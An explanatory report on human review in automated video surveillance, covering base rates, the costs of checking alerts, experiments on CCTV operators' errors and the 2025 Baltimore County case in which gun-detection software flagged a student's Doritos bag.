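# Human review in automated video surveillance and monitoring

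## How automated video monitoring works and when a human check pays

Automated video monitoring uses computer vision software to scan camera footage for particular things, such as a gun, a wanted person's face, a patient who has fallen, an abandoned bag or a lost hiker. Police forces, schools, hospitals, transport companies and rescue teams use it, mostly because they have many more cameras than people to watch them. In most of these systems, the software raises an alert, and a person reviews it and decides whether anybody should act.

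Human review takes time and money, and the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how rare the event is, how well the reviewer tells real alerts from false ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The calculation is mostly multiplication, and it can show that the same reviewer, looking at the same kind of picture, saves a great deal on one system and does net harm on another.

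### From camera to response

A digital camera records a scene as a grid of pixels, each stored as a number that represents a colour, and a video is a sequence of these grids, called frames. Idrees, Shah and Surette (2018), in *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision*, explain how software uses those numbers to produce a warning. People collect images and label each one "weapons" or "not weapons". Training on these examples adjusts the software until it can calculate the probability that an unlabelled image shows a weapon. The trained software, called a detector, scans video and gives each frame or clip a score. Face recognition also produces a score, which measures how similar a face in the frame is to a face in a database.

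Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector sends an alert. The alert typically contains a still or a few seconds of video, with the place and time. A reviewer looks at it and confirms or cancels the alert. If the reviewer confirms it, someone responds. For example, a guard walks over, a nurse runs to the room, or two officers stop a man outside a station. Idrees and colleagues emphasize this response because the research they cite suggests that cameras lose their deterrent effect unless somebody turns up.

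The system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert when nothing relevant happened. A false negative, or miss, is a real event for which the detector raised no alert, or whose alert a reviewer wrongly cancelled. Lowering the alert threshold lets the detector catch more real events but also produces more false alerts, such as umbrellas mistaken for guns, and raising it does the reverse. Some umbrellas score higher than some guns, so no threshold eliminates both errors.

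### Where a person can stand

"Keeping a human in the loop" can mean several quite different jobs.

The most common role for a human reviewer is to confirm alerts before anyone acts on them. The reviewer can remove false positives but never sees the events the detector missed, and may cancel some real alerts by mistake. Review therefore can't raise the share of real events that get a response, and each real alert the reviewer cancels lowers it. If the detector catches 90% of events and the reviewer passes 95% of the real alerts, the system catches 85.5%. People can easily mistake a promise that a human checks every alert for the much stronger promise that a human checks everything.

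In principle, an operator who watches the feeds alongside the detector can catch what it misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied a similar arrangement with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An automatic alert that was right about three times in four helped them. The traffic stayed on the display, so a pilot could spot a conflict even when the alert was silent.

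Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance is responding when the alarm sounds, and false alerts reduce it. Reliance is not checking the raw picture while the alarm is silent, and misses reduce it. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert's threshold, so that it made sixteen false alerts and four misses instead of ten of each, the pilots complied less but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers have some justification for accepting extra false alerts. That conclusion applies poorly to cameras, because 46 of every 80 passing aircraft in those sessions were on a conflicting course. Real guns are far rarer in gun-detection footage, so lowering the threshold there can add hundreds of false alerts for each additional real one.

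A third arrangement starts the response at once and lets a person call it off. The check then doesn't delay the response to real events, but every false alert also triggers a response that continues until someone stops it. The arrangement therefore suits responses that do little harm in their first minutes, such as sending an ambulance, which can turn back. It is less suitable when officers might pin someone to the pavement before the reviewer calls them off, because cancelling the response can't undo that harm.

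Finally, a person can audit samples after the fact. This is too late to help the cases sampled, but it can measure how well the detector and the reviewers are doing. Sampling only alerts shows how many were false but not how many events the detector missed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a paper on systems that learn which cases to hand to people, models a related limit, in which feedback on a case arrives only once a person has finished reviewing it. To find misses, an auditor has to look at footage that raised no alert, which is nearly hopeless when events are rare. If ten million clips contain one real event, a random sample of 10,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. Staged tests, with an actor and a prop, are the more practical way to estimate the miss rate.

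### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Two more quantities are needed. The base rate is how often the event occurs among everything the detector scans. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. They are connected by Bayes' theorem:

precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-alert rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a camera network produces ten million clips, and exactly one shows a real event. A very good detector catches 90% of real events and raises a false alert on only 1 clip in 100,000. On average, it will raise about 100 false alerts and 0.9 true ones. Its precision is 0.9 out of 100.9, or about 0.9%.

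If a reviewer then passes 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, 5 false alerts and 0.855 true ones remain, so precision rises to about 15%. She has removed 95 of the 100 false alarms, but responders to a confirmed alert will still find nothing about six times in seven. She also rejects 5% of the true alerts, so slightly fewer real events get a response. For half of the confirmed alerts to be real, she would have to pass fewer than one false alert in a hundred.

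These results don't mean that the detector is bad, because precision also depends on the base rate of the event. If the same detector, with the same error rates, looks for something that appears in one of every 10,000 clips, ten million clips will contain 1,000 real events. The detector will catch 900 of them and still raise about 100 false alerts, for a precision of 90%.

Human factors researchers made this argument about other alarms long before gun detection software went on sale. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate can give drivers mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. *The Ratio of False to Valid Alerts is Key* (2009), an article in the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, applied the point to software that looks for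 abandoned bags. People put their bags down all the time, but a bag that turns out to be a bomb might appear once a decade or less. IPVM roughly estimated, without field data, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms would be valid. If anything, that estimate was too high, since three false alerts a day add up to almost 11,000 over ten years.

The bag example also shows that precision depends on what counts as the event. Many of those alerts are correct if the event is "a bag without an owner nearby", but nearly all of them are false if it is "a bomb". A vendor can quote the precision for unattended bags, and a buyer can mistake it for the precision for bombs.

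Accuracy on a test collection does not show how precise a system will be in use either. Idrees and colleagues reported in 2018 that algorithms scored above 90% on easy collections of human actions and about 60% on hard ones, and they expected the lower level to produce many false hits in police work. Those figures are now out of date, but newer scores have the same limitation, because researchers fill test collections with many examples of each action, while a real corridor may go ten years without an incident.

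### When a check pays

A person who receives an alert can act on it immediately, ignore it, or have a reviewer check it first. The option with the lowest average loss depends on seven numbers. The values in this table are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the alert is real | varies |
| M | cost of missing a real event | 1,000 |
| F | cost of responding to a false alert | 10 |
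| D | cost of the delay when a real alert waits for review | 20 |
| R | cost of the review itself | 0.1 |
| h | share of real alerts the reviewer passes | 0.95 |
| f | share of false alerts the reviewer passes | 0.05 |

Acting on an alert at once is a mistake only if the alert is false, so it costs (1 − p)F on average. Ignoring the alert is a mistake only if it is real, so that costs pM on average. Reviewing it always costs the fee R. If the alert is real, the reviewer either cancels it, which adds M, or passes it late, which adds D. If it is false, the reviewer sometimes passes it anyway, which adds F.

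| Choice | Expected cost | At p = 0.009 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | (1 − p)F | 9.9 | 5 |
| Ignore | pM | 9.0 | 500 |
| Review first | p[(1 − h)M + hD] + (1 − p)fF + R | 1.2 | 35 |

At p = 0.009, the precision of the detector in the example above, the reviewer cuts the cost of each alert from about 9 to 1.2. At p = 0.5, review costs 35 units per alert, seven times as much as acting at once. About 25 of those units come from the one in twenty real alerts that she wrongly cancels, and most of the rest come from delay. Even with a perfect reviewer (h = 1 and f = 0), the check would still cost more than acting at once, at about 10 units per alert, because half of the alerts are real and the check delays all of them.

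Doctors face the same three options when they decide whether to treat a patient, send him home or order a test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives the principle that a test has a cost and makes sense only if the result may change what the doctor does. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that there is no point in testing him, because even a negative result would leave the probability above the level that justifies treatment.

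An alert with p = 0.5 is like that patient's case. The reviewer cancels 5% of real alerts and 95% of false ones, so if she cancels this one, there is still a 5% chance that it is real. Ignoring it would then cost 50 on average and responding would cost 9.5, so it is better to respond anyway, and her answer doesn't change the decision. At p = 0.009, her answer does change the decision. A cancelled alert has about a 1-in-2,000 chance of being real and can safely be dropped, while a confirmed one has about a 15% chance and deserves a response.

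*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* credits the physicians Pauker and Kassirer with the two thresholds that follow from this reasoning. A doctor should rule the disease out without a test when its probability is below the testing threshold, and treat without a test when it is above the test-treatment threshold. With the invented numbers here, a review is worthwhile when p is between about 0.06% and 12%. An alert that has passed one review is real about 15% of the time, so a second review by an equally good, independent reviewer would not be worthwhile.

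Software can apply such boundaries to each alert separately because each has its own score. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a scheme with two thresholds. The system dismisses alerts that score below the lower threshold, acts on those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. They show that if the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, review helps most where the probability is one half, because the software's guess is most likely to be wrong there, and that additional reviews help less and less.

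A review is most valuable when acting on an alert and ignoring it have the same expected cost, which happens at p = F/(F + M). This probability is one half if a miss and a false response are equally costly, but about 1% if a miss is a hundred times as costly. A control room that sends its reviewers the "uncertain" alerts around 0.5 may therefore be sending them the wrong ones when misses are much more costly.

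Muric and Minton assume calibrated scores, which means that 95% of all cases scored 0.95 are real. Raw detector scores may not be calibrated. A detector trained on a collection where half of the images show weapons can give 0.95 to an umbrella in a place where weapons almost never appear, and the true p for that alert may be well under 1%. Someone has to work out from past alerts how often a given score was right on those cameras. Muric and Minton also assume that the reviewer never errs. Under that assumption, more review never makes the decisions worse, and only the budget limits it.

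Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, drop the assumption that the reviewer is perfect. They use a classifier to predict which days the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon, and a rule to decide which days to pass to an expert. Their main scenario counts a missed warm day as a loss of 100, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. The rule has the same form as the one above, but without the delay.

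Human review raises the number of correct decisions only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on the cases sent to review. In one study, the software was right on 93% of the days sent to review. Even a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

In the same paper, adjusting the classifier's threshold to suit the costs, with no reviewer, brought the average cost down to 0.596 a day. Adding a perfect reviewer brought it to 0.567 under the paper's own rule and to 0.416 under a simpler, older one. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, the cost under the paper's rule was 1.563, even though the rule took her error rate into account. A badly set threshold can therefore make a human check look much more useful than it is, so the fair comparison is with the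 best the software can do alone. The reviewers in this study were simulated, and their mistakes fell evenly on easy and hard days. Real people make more mistakes on the hard days, which are the ones a sensible rule sends them.

### Setting the threshold for the pair

The cost rule takes the alerts as given, but whoever runs the system also chooses the threshold that triggers them. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied this choice for flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms. They treated the machine and the operator as two noisy detectors in a row, where the operator looks at the data only after the machine raises an alert and then confirms or rejects it. Designers normally set the threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the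 machine and operator together, and that adjusting it to account for the operator's workload can bring large gains.

This example again uses the invented camera network, with ten million clips, one real event and the costs in the table above, but the detector now has three possible settings. The last two columns give the total expected cost, including the cost of missed events.

| Threshold | Events caught | False alerts | Cost if responders act on every alert | Cost with a reviewer |
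|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 10 | 400 | 354 |
| Middle | 90% | 100 | 1,100 | 222 |
| Loose | 99% | 1,000 | 10,010 | 678 |

The strict setting is clearly best without a reviewer. Adding a reviewer makes the middle setting best, because checks cost little enough to justify ninety more false alerts for a better chance of catching the event. An organisation that tunes its detector before hiring reviewers would stay on the strict setting and get very little for their wages, because 300 of the 354 units in the strict row come from events the detector never flagged, which reviewers cannot catch.

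The table optimistically assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on the hundredth alert as on the tenth. If the heavier flow at the middle setting cut the share of real alerts she passes from 95% to below 80%, the strict setting would be cheaper again. Sorkin and Woods include workload in their analysis, and it weighs against the looser settings that cheap checks favour. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary of that analysis, a person with an alarm may do better than a person without one only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

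Sorkin and Woods also allowed for the machine's and the operator's evidence to be partly correlated. This matters a lot for video, because a reviewer who sees the same blurred frame that the detector scored has little independent information. A phone in a dark hand that looks like a pistol to the detector at that resolution may well look like one to the reviewer too. A second camera angle, or the ten seconds of video before the alert, would probably help the reviewer more than extra time with the same still. For the same reason, h and f have to be estimated by testing reviewers on real alerts rather than ordinary clips, since real alerts are the cases hard enough to have got past the detector.

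### Whose costs, and which reviewer

The rule adds up all the costs as if one person bore them. In practice, the victim of an attack bears the cost of a miss or a delay, a wrongly stopped passer-by bears much of the cost of a false response, and the organisation that sets the threshold pays for the reviewers. A police force that counts only its officers' time might well set F at 10, far lower than a person stopped at gunpoint would set it.

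The choice of F can reverse the answer. If F rises from 10 to 1,000, a wrong response is as bad as a miss. At p = 0.5, acting at once then has an expected loss of 500, compared with about 60 for reviewing, so the check that was wasteful at the lower F becomes essential. At p = 0.009, the expected loss is about 50 for reviewing and 9 for ignoring the alert. Even after a competent reviewer confirms an alert, it is still false about 85% of the time, which is too often to justify such a harmful response. The sensible course would be to switch the detector off or find a milder response.

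The harm from delay also depends on the use. When investigators search recorded footage, the event is over, and a check that takes an hour may do almost no harm. During a shooting, a delay of seconds matters. D also varies within one control room, because alerts arrive in bunches. If ten come in together and each takes thirty seconds to check, the last one gets its answer after five minutes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the general point that when the number of experts is limited, the drawback of handing them a case depends on how busy they already are.

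The reviewer's error rates also depend on the length of the queue. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an operator who examines evidence sent back by a drone. The operator starts with an estimate of how likely an anomaly is and gathers noisy evidence over time. Her chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Each further second on one piece of evidence makes that decision somewhat better but delays everything behind it in the queue, which the model penalizes. The best time to spend on an item therefore shrinks as the queue grows, so an operator who follows the best policy will have worse h and f when the queue is longer, even if she is not tired or bored.

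That starting point matters for rare events. An operator who expects a false alarm begins closer to "nothing there" and needs stronger evidence to decide otherwise, which lowers both f and h. With a precision of 0.9%, she has good reason to expect one. Srivastava and colleagues, however, reset the operator's belief to one half whenever it falls below that, so the operator in their model can never come to expect that the next alert will be false. They take this step from neuroscience research on how people detect changes.

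## Operators in the CCTV control room: what experiments show

The reviewer in the worked examples passes 95% of real alerts and 5% of false ones. Those values are invented, and people in experiments have often done worse. Some experiments used closed-circuit television (CCTV) footage. Others used simulated luggage scans or sonar images of the seabed, which involve the similar task of finding a dangerous object among many harmless ones.

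### Watching without software

In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) tested 84 infantry soldiers who monitored CCTV as part of their duties and 87 students and university staff who had never done so. Each person watched a single screen, played the part of a CCTV operator and described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground. The footage showed an alley where, near the end, four people pushed each other about, appeared to do a drug deal and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman walked into the back of the scene. Half of the participants saw a version in which she put a parcel on the ground. In the other version, she wore a pirate costume with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder. In both versions, she looked straight into the camera and stayed in view for nine seconds.

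Of the 171 participants who didn't know she was coming, 66% failed to report the unexpected woman correctly afterwards. The failure rate was 79% for the pirate and 55% for the woman with the parcel. The researchers had asked another 20 people to look for her, and all of them spotted her. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else.

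The size of the effect depends on the scoring. Some participants noticed a figure but described it incorrectly, including one who remembered a "man with a saxophone". When the researchers accepted any mention of someone in the background, the miss rate fell to 39% overall and to 24% for the woman with the parcel. The stricter score seems more relevant to security, since an operator who noticed a figure but no parcel would have nothing useful to report.

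Experience made no detectable difference. The soldiers missed the parcel somewhat more often than the civilians (61% against 50%) and the pirate somewhat less often (76% against 81%), but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The 16 soldiers with more than ten years of monitoring experience did not clearly do better either. However, the soldiers watched CCTV for only about four to eight hours a month, an average of 250 hours in total on the lower figure, and they had never seen this alley. The result is therefore weaker evidence about full-time operators who know the streets they watch.

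Real control rooms are harder in other ways. In *See no evil*, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues cite rooms where one person monitored up to 50 screens or was responsible for up to 175 cameras. *Looking for trouble*, a paper on operators' eye movements, describes an older experiment with prison cameras in which viewers detected 83% of suspicious events on four monitors and 84% on nine, but only 64% on sixteen. The number of screens may not be the cause of this drop, because Hodgetts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which detection fell as the amount of visual information rose, whether it came from one scene or several.

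Nobody can watch 175 cameras at once, so operators choose which ones to watch. Hodgetts and colleagues report that they go by recent experience, such as a run of car crime in one car park, and by prejudice, such as a habit of following young men in hooded sweatshirts. Some employers tell them only to "look out for incidents". *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), a field study with 38 operators and 13 managers in 13 control rooms, found poorly configured technology among other failures. Many of the events that unaided operators miss must therefore happen on cameras that nobody is looking at. The best argument for detection software is that it can scan every feed at once, including those.

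### Rare targets are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they look at every image. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), as summarized by Näsholm and colleagues, varied how many bags contained a target in a simulated luggage-screening task. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One reason, according to research cited in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), is that people give up the search sooner when they seldom find anything.

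The relevant prevalence for someone who reviews alerts is the detector's precision. In the invented camera network it was about 0.9%, which is close to Wolfe's worst condition. If the reviewer missed 30% of real alerts instead of 5%, the expected cost of reviewing an alert would rise from 1.2 to 3.4 units. Review would still be worthwhile, since ignoring the alert costs 9 units, but it would save 5.6 units instead of 7.8.

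The effect might be smaller when people review alerts than when they screen luggage. Detectors often draw a box around the suspicious object, so the reviewer can't miss it by ending her search too soon. She can still mistake a dangerous object for an umbrella if that is what she expects to see.

### The claim that operators miss 45% of screen activity

Companies that sell detection software often cite a more dramatic number, usually that a CCTV operator misses 45% of screen activity after 12 minutes, or after 20. ASIS's *Human and Tech Collaboration*, a 2026 article by a co-founder of the security software company HiveWatch, gives the 20-minute version and credits "past research" from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, without naming a study. Security Buyer's *Two-speed brains explain CCTV blindness* puts the loss at over 90% of information after 20 minutes, also without naming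 the research. *The Human Ceiling*, a white paper from the vendor Ambient.ai, cites a 1948 study by Mackworth and a 1999 report from the National Institute of Justice and Sandia, but for a different claim, that detection declines to below acceptable levels after about 20 minutes.

None of these sources leads to an experiment that measured 45%. The two numbers for 20 minutes are also too far apart to both describe a typical operator. And a percentage of "screen activity" missed has no clear meaning until someone defines which activity counts, because an operator who ignores ordinary pedestrians hasn't missed anything relevant. Unless someone produces the original experiment, buyers should disregard the figure.

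The weaker claim that attention flags over time has much better support. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several decades of research in which people became worse at detecting infrequent signals the longer they watched. The literature survey *Human Factors of CCTV* describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which viewers watched videos of a person reaching for an object and had to detect occasional threatening actions. Detection declined over time, but according to Näsholm and colleagues, only when the picture was degraded.

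Their own experiment found no decline. Half of the participants watched a clip of about 2 minutes, and 58% of them missed the woman with the parcel. The other half watched a clip of about 43 minutes, and 52% missed her. This doesn't show that long shifts are harmless, because the extra footage was mostly an empty alley and the start of the fight may have made viewers alert again. *Human Factors of CCTV* also cites advice that operators are more attentive when they work in 20-minute blocks with five minutes' rest between them, and that inspections of level crossings should last less than five minutes. This advice is useful for planning a rota but doesn't include a miss rate.

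### What changes when software raises alerts

An alert shows the operator where to look and can also show the detector's confidence. *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, 2013) examined how displayed confidence, system accuracy and task difficulty affected people who used a simulated automatic detector to detect and track targets. The researchers measured participants' reliance on the system, perceived workload and performance on a simultaneous second task. Performance on the second task indicates spare mental capacity, since people do better on it when the main task takes less effort.

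When the system displayed reliable information about its confidence, operators' workload fell significantly and their spare capacity rose. These findings concern effort and don't establish that operators caught more incidents.

The findings also depend on the confidence figures being reliable. A poorly calibrated detector that shows 95% confidence in an umbrella would give the operator a reason to relax when they should be alert. It was still unsettled in 2025 whether a confidence figure improves decisions, and Smith and colleagues called it an open question that year for the sonar cues they studied.

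*Hybrid Security Systems* describes an experiment on detection in which AI assistance made untrained people faster and gave them more hits, but they also made more mistakes. Trained people became faster and missed less without making more mistakes. An organisation that buys a detector so that it can hire less skilled operators may therefore get more false responses along with the additional detections.

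Combining cameras with other evidence can also improve alerts. IET (2010), the British engineering institution, published a talk about a prototype for road control rooms. Automatic incident detection on existing movable cameras had an unacceptably high false-alarm rate. The designers combined its alerts with historical data and live readings from sensors in the road, and showed operators only the stretches where something might have happened. Operators found incidents about three minutes faster with the system than without it.

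The University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* summarizes an eye-tracking study which suggests that CCTV operators can anticipate trouble very quickly but wait about two seconds before judging it, which gives them time to take in more. A reviewer with a single frame can't learn more by waiting, so even a correct alert may need more than a still picture.

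### Telling people which way the detector leans

Two detectors can be equally accurate overall but make different kinds of mistakes. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helps to tell people which kind a detector tends to make. Seventy adults, recruited at a university for course credit, searched sonar images for naval mines, with and without a detector that drew a rectangle around anything it scored as a mine. Half of the images contained a mine. The researchers used the detector at two settings, both 83% accurate.

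| Detector setting | Mines found, of 50 | False alerts, of 50 empty images | Precision | Participants' accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alerts | 39 | 6 | 87% | 81% |
| More false alerts | 45 | 12 | 79% | 82% |

Before each set of images, half of the participants heard which setting the detector was on, what its false-alarm rate was and whether to expect it to find more or fewer mines. The other half got no such information. The uninformed participants were more willing to report a mine when the detector raised more false alerts, even though mines were equally common at both settings. Knocton and colleagues suggest that this may be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. The informed participants answered in much the same way at both settings, and they trusted the detector more.

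Participants did not become significantly better at telling a mine from a rock, and the detector did not help much. They were right 70% of the time in their first unaided block and 84% in their second. With the detector, they did no better than they did alone after some practice, and no better than the detector did without them. Their ability to tell mines from other objects was significantly worse with the setting that gave more false alerts than in the second unaided block. If the comparison had included only the first unaided block, the detector would have appeared to cause an improvement that probably came from practice.

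Telling operators how a detector errs takes little effort, and it seems to keep their decisions from shifting when its settings change. But precision, the share of alerts that are real, may be a better number to give them than the false-alarm rate. In this laboratory, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 24% had a precision of 79%. If only one image in 10,000 contained a mine, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.04%, or one real mine in every 2,700 alerts, but operators would still be told 24%. Knocton and colleagues propose that future experiments give people the precision instead.

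### How false alerts and misses change behaviour

False alerts reduce an operator's compliance with the alerts that sound, and misses reduce her reliance on the detector's silence.

There is strong evidence that people respond more slowly or weakly to alerts after many false ones. People in hospitals and control rooms usually call this alarm fatigue, and an older name is the cry-wolf effect. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people supervising a simulated drone responded to alerts more slowly and less accurately when the system had a high false-alarm rate. Knocton and colleagues cite several studies in which people complied with alerts less as the share of correct alerts (precision) fell.

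The word "fatigue" is slightly misleading, because even a well-rested operator who has found an umbrella in each of a hundred alerts would reasonably expect another. The harm begins when she cancels the next alert without looking at it properly, because the organisation is then paying for a check that she isn't doing.

Both the number and the kind of false alerts matter. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even when it was perfect on hard ones. They also cite a luggage experiment in which people found threats more accurately when the false alerts were for objects that looked clearly different from the threats. An obvious false alert may therefore reduce trust in the detector, even though it is the easiest kind to reject. A more plausible one would reduce trust less but might well send officers to the wrong person.

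A detector's misses can change how closely operators watch the feeds between alerts. Operators have a reason to keep checking if they sometimes spot a fight that the detector missed, and a reason to stop if they never do. Psychologists call it complacency when an operator monitors too little and failures follow. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

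The two effects aren't fully separate. An operator can't watch the other cameras while she is checking false alerts, so false alerts reduce monitoring even if she doesn't trust the detector at all.

A camera operator also gets much more feedback about false alerts than about misses. She can tell that an alert is false as soon as she opens it, but she learns of a miss only if she happens to be watching or somebody reports the incident. Suppose the invented network has one real event a year. Each year she will see about 100 false alerts, while the detector will miss an event only about once in ten years. The false alerts erode her compliance every week, but she rarely learns of a miss that would correct her reliance. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the extreme case, where operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours underestimate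 the chance of an error and trust the system too much.

It would be unfair to blame operators for missing events on feeds where the detector has raised no alarm. Nearly all of these feeds are uneventful, and nobody can watch uneventful feeds closely for years. But an organisation that uses operators to catch events the detector misses should not count on them to catch many unless it has tested them.

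### Reviewing alerts after a night without sleep

Control rooms run all night, so tiredness could change any of these results. Smith and colleagues kept 36 trained service members awake for more than 24 hours and had them search sonar images in four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each set of images contained ten targets, five of the main type. In three sessions, software marked possible targets of the main type with a dashed circle, and the participants accepted or rejected each mark. They searched without marks in the other session, which was always one of the two daytime sessions.

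When the participants were alert, they found about as many of the main targets with the marks (79.4%) as without them (78.7%). Performance held up overnight, at 80.5% in the third session and 78.3% in the last, but nobody did the night sessions without the marks, so this can't be credited to the software. Smith and colleagues think expertise is a more likely explanation, because trained people in their earlier study had kept up their performance through a similar night without any marks.

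Tiredness did make people worse at judging their own work. Their confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while their confidence in correct finds stayed the same. A control room that asks reviewers how sure they are should therefore give the answer less weight at the end of a long night. Trust in the software fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although participants accepted and rejected its marks at much the same rates as before. Repeated use may have caused some of that fall, because the tired sessions always came last.

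The study also measured real versions of the reviewer's two invented error rates. Its trained participants rejected about a fifth of the correct marks and accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. At those rates, only about 3% of the confirmed alerts in the invented camera network would be real, compared with 15% for the invented reviewer. These values should not be used in calculations about cameras, because sonar shadows may be much harder to judge than a clear picture of a man with an umbrella. But they show how much worse a trained person can do than the invented reviewer's 95% and 5%.

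### From frequent targets to events seen once in years

Targets were far more common in these experiments than guns or bombs are in most camera footage. Half of the images in Knocton's experiment contained a mine, and even Wolfe's rarest condition had one target per hundred bags. Much lower rates are hard to test. To show reviewers 100 real targets at a rate of one in 10,000 alerts, a laboratory would need a million judgments. At thirty seconds each, these would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

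The share of missed targets roughly doubled when prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, and nearly doubled again at 1%, so it would be surprising if reviewers did better at one in 10,000. The size of the change is harder to predict, because results at three prevalence levels aren't enough to show whether the miss rate levels off near 30% or keeps climbing. Real reviewers may also have training, colleagues to ask and a strong reason to care about the result, which could help them do better than experimental subjects.

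Inattentional blindness probably carries over to real control rooms better than the detection rates do. The woman appeared once, without warning, while Näsholm's participants were attending to something else, and a real operator would encounter a parcel in much the same way. But the participants knew they were in an experiment and had good reason to expect something to happen, unlike an operator on an ordinary night shift.

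A control room can estimate what share of real alerts its reviewers would confirm by mixing staged alerts into the normal flow, without telling the reviewers which are which, and measuring the share they confirm. However, a reviewer who sees a staged gun every week, instead of a real one once in ten years, will probably look harder. This is good for safety, but the measured rate then holds only as long as the staged alerts continue.

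## Gun detection in American schools

A reviewer can also correctly dismiss an alert without preventing a police response. On 20 October 2025, three officials in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewed an alert about a possible gun outside Kenwood High School and cancelled it within about two minutes. Police still arrived seventeen minutes later, drew their guns and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos.

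The alert came from Gun Detect, which the Virginia company Omnilert sells to schools. It scans footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes two human checks on the system's alerts. Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before passing them to the school's security personnel. School officials then decide whether to involve the police. By Omnilert's count, more than 600 schools in 50 districts have the system.

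Baltimore County introduced gun detection in its schools in 2023 and had it in all 165 by the following spring. The Baltimore Banner reported that it cost $2.6 million for three years. The district says the system covers more than 7,000 cameras, while state investigators counted 9,500, so the county pays very roughly $90 to $125 per camera per year.

Figures in the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) help explain why districts buy camera software. Walk-through weapons scanners that use AI cost Maryland districts about $100,000 each, and each entrance needs two to four staff while students arrive. Camera software costs about $3,000 per school to set up, plus $100 to $300 per camera per year, and needs no staff at the entrances. But the Center, a state agency, advises having a person verify every alert from any of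 these systems, because none is completely accurate.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Most of this timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the students filed, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review. |
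| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police sergeant who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | Kenwood's principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours are over, so he calls the local precinct. |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers. |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

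Taki Allen was waiting outside with three friends for a ride home from football practice. According to the students' account in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns in their hands. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the police detained all four but searched only one.

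The district's rules gave the principal no say over the alert. The central safety office validates or cancels each alert, and it calls the police only if it validates one. Principals and other staff receive the same notifications "for awareness". But a principal who has a picture of a possible gunman on her phone can still contact a police officer directly. Cancelling the alert in Omnilert's system had no effect on the response the principal started outside it.

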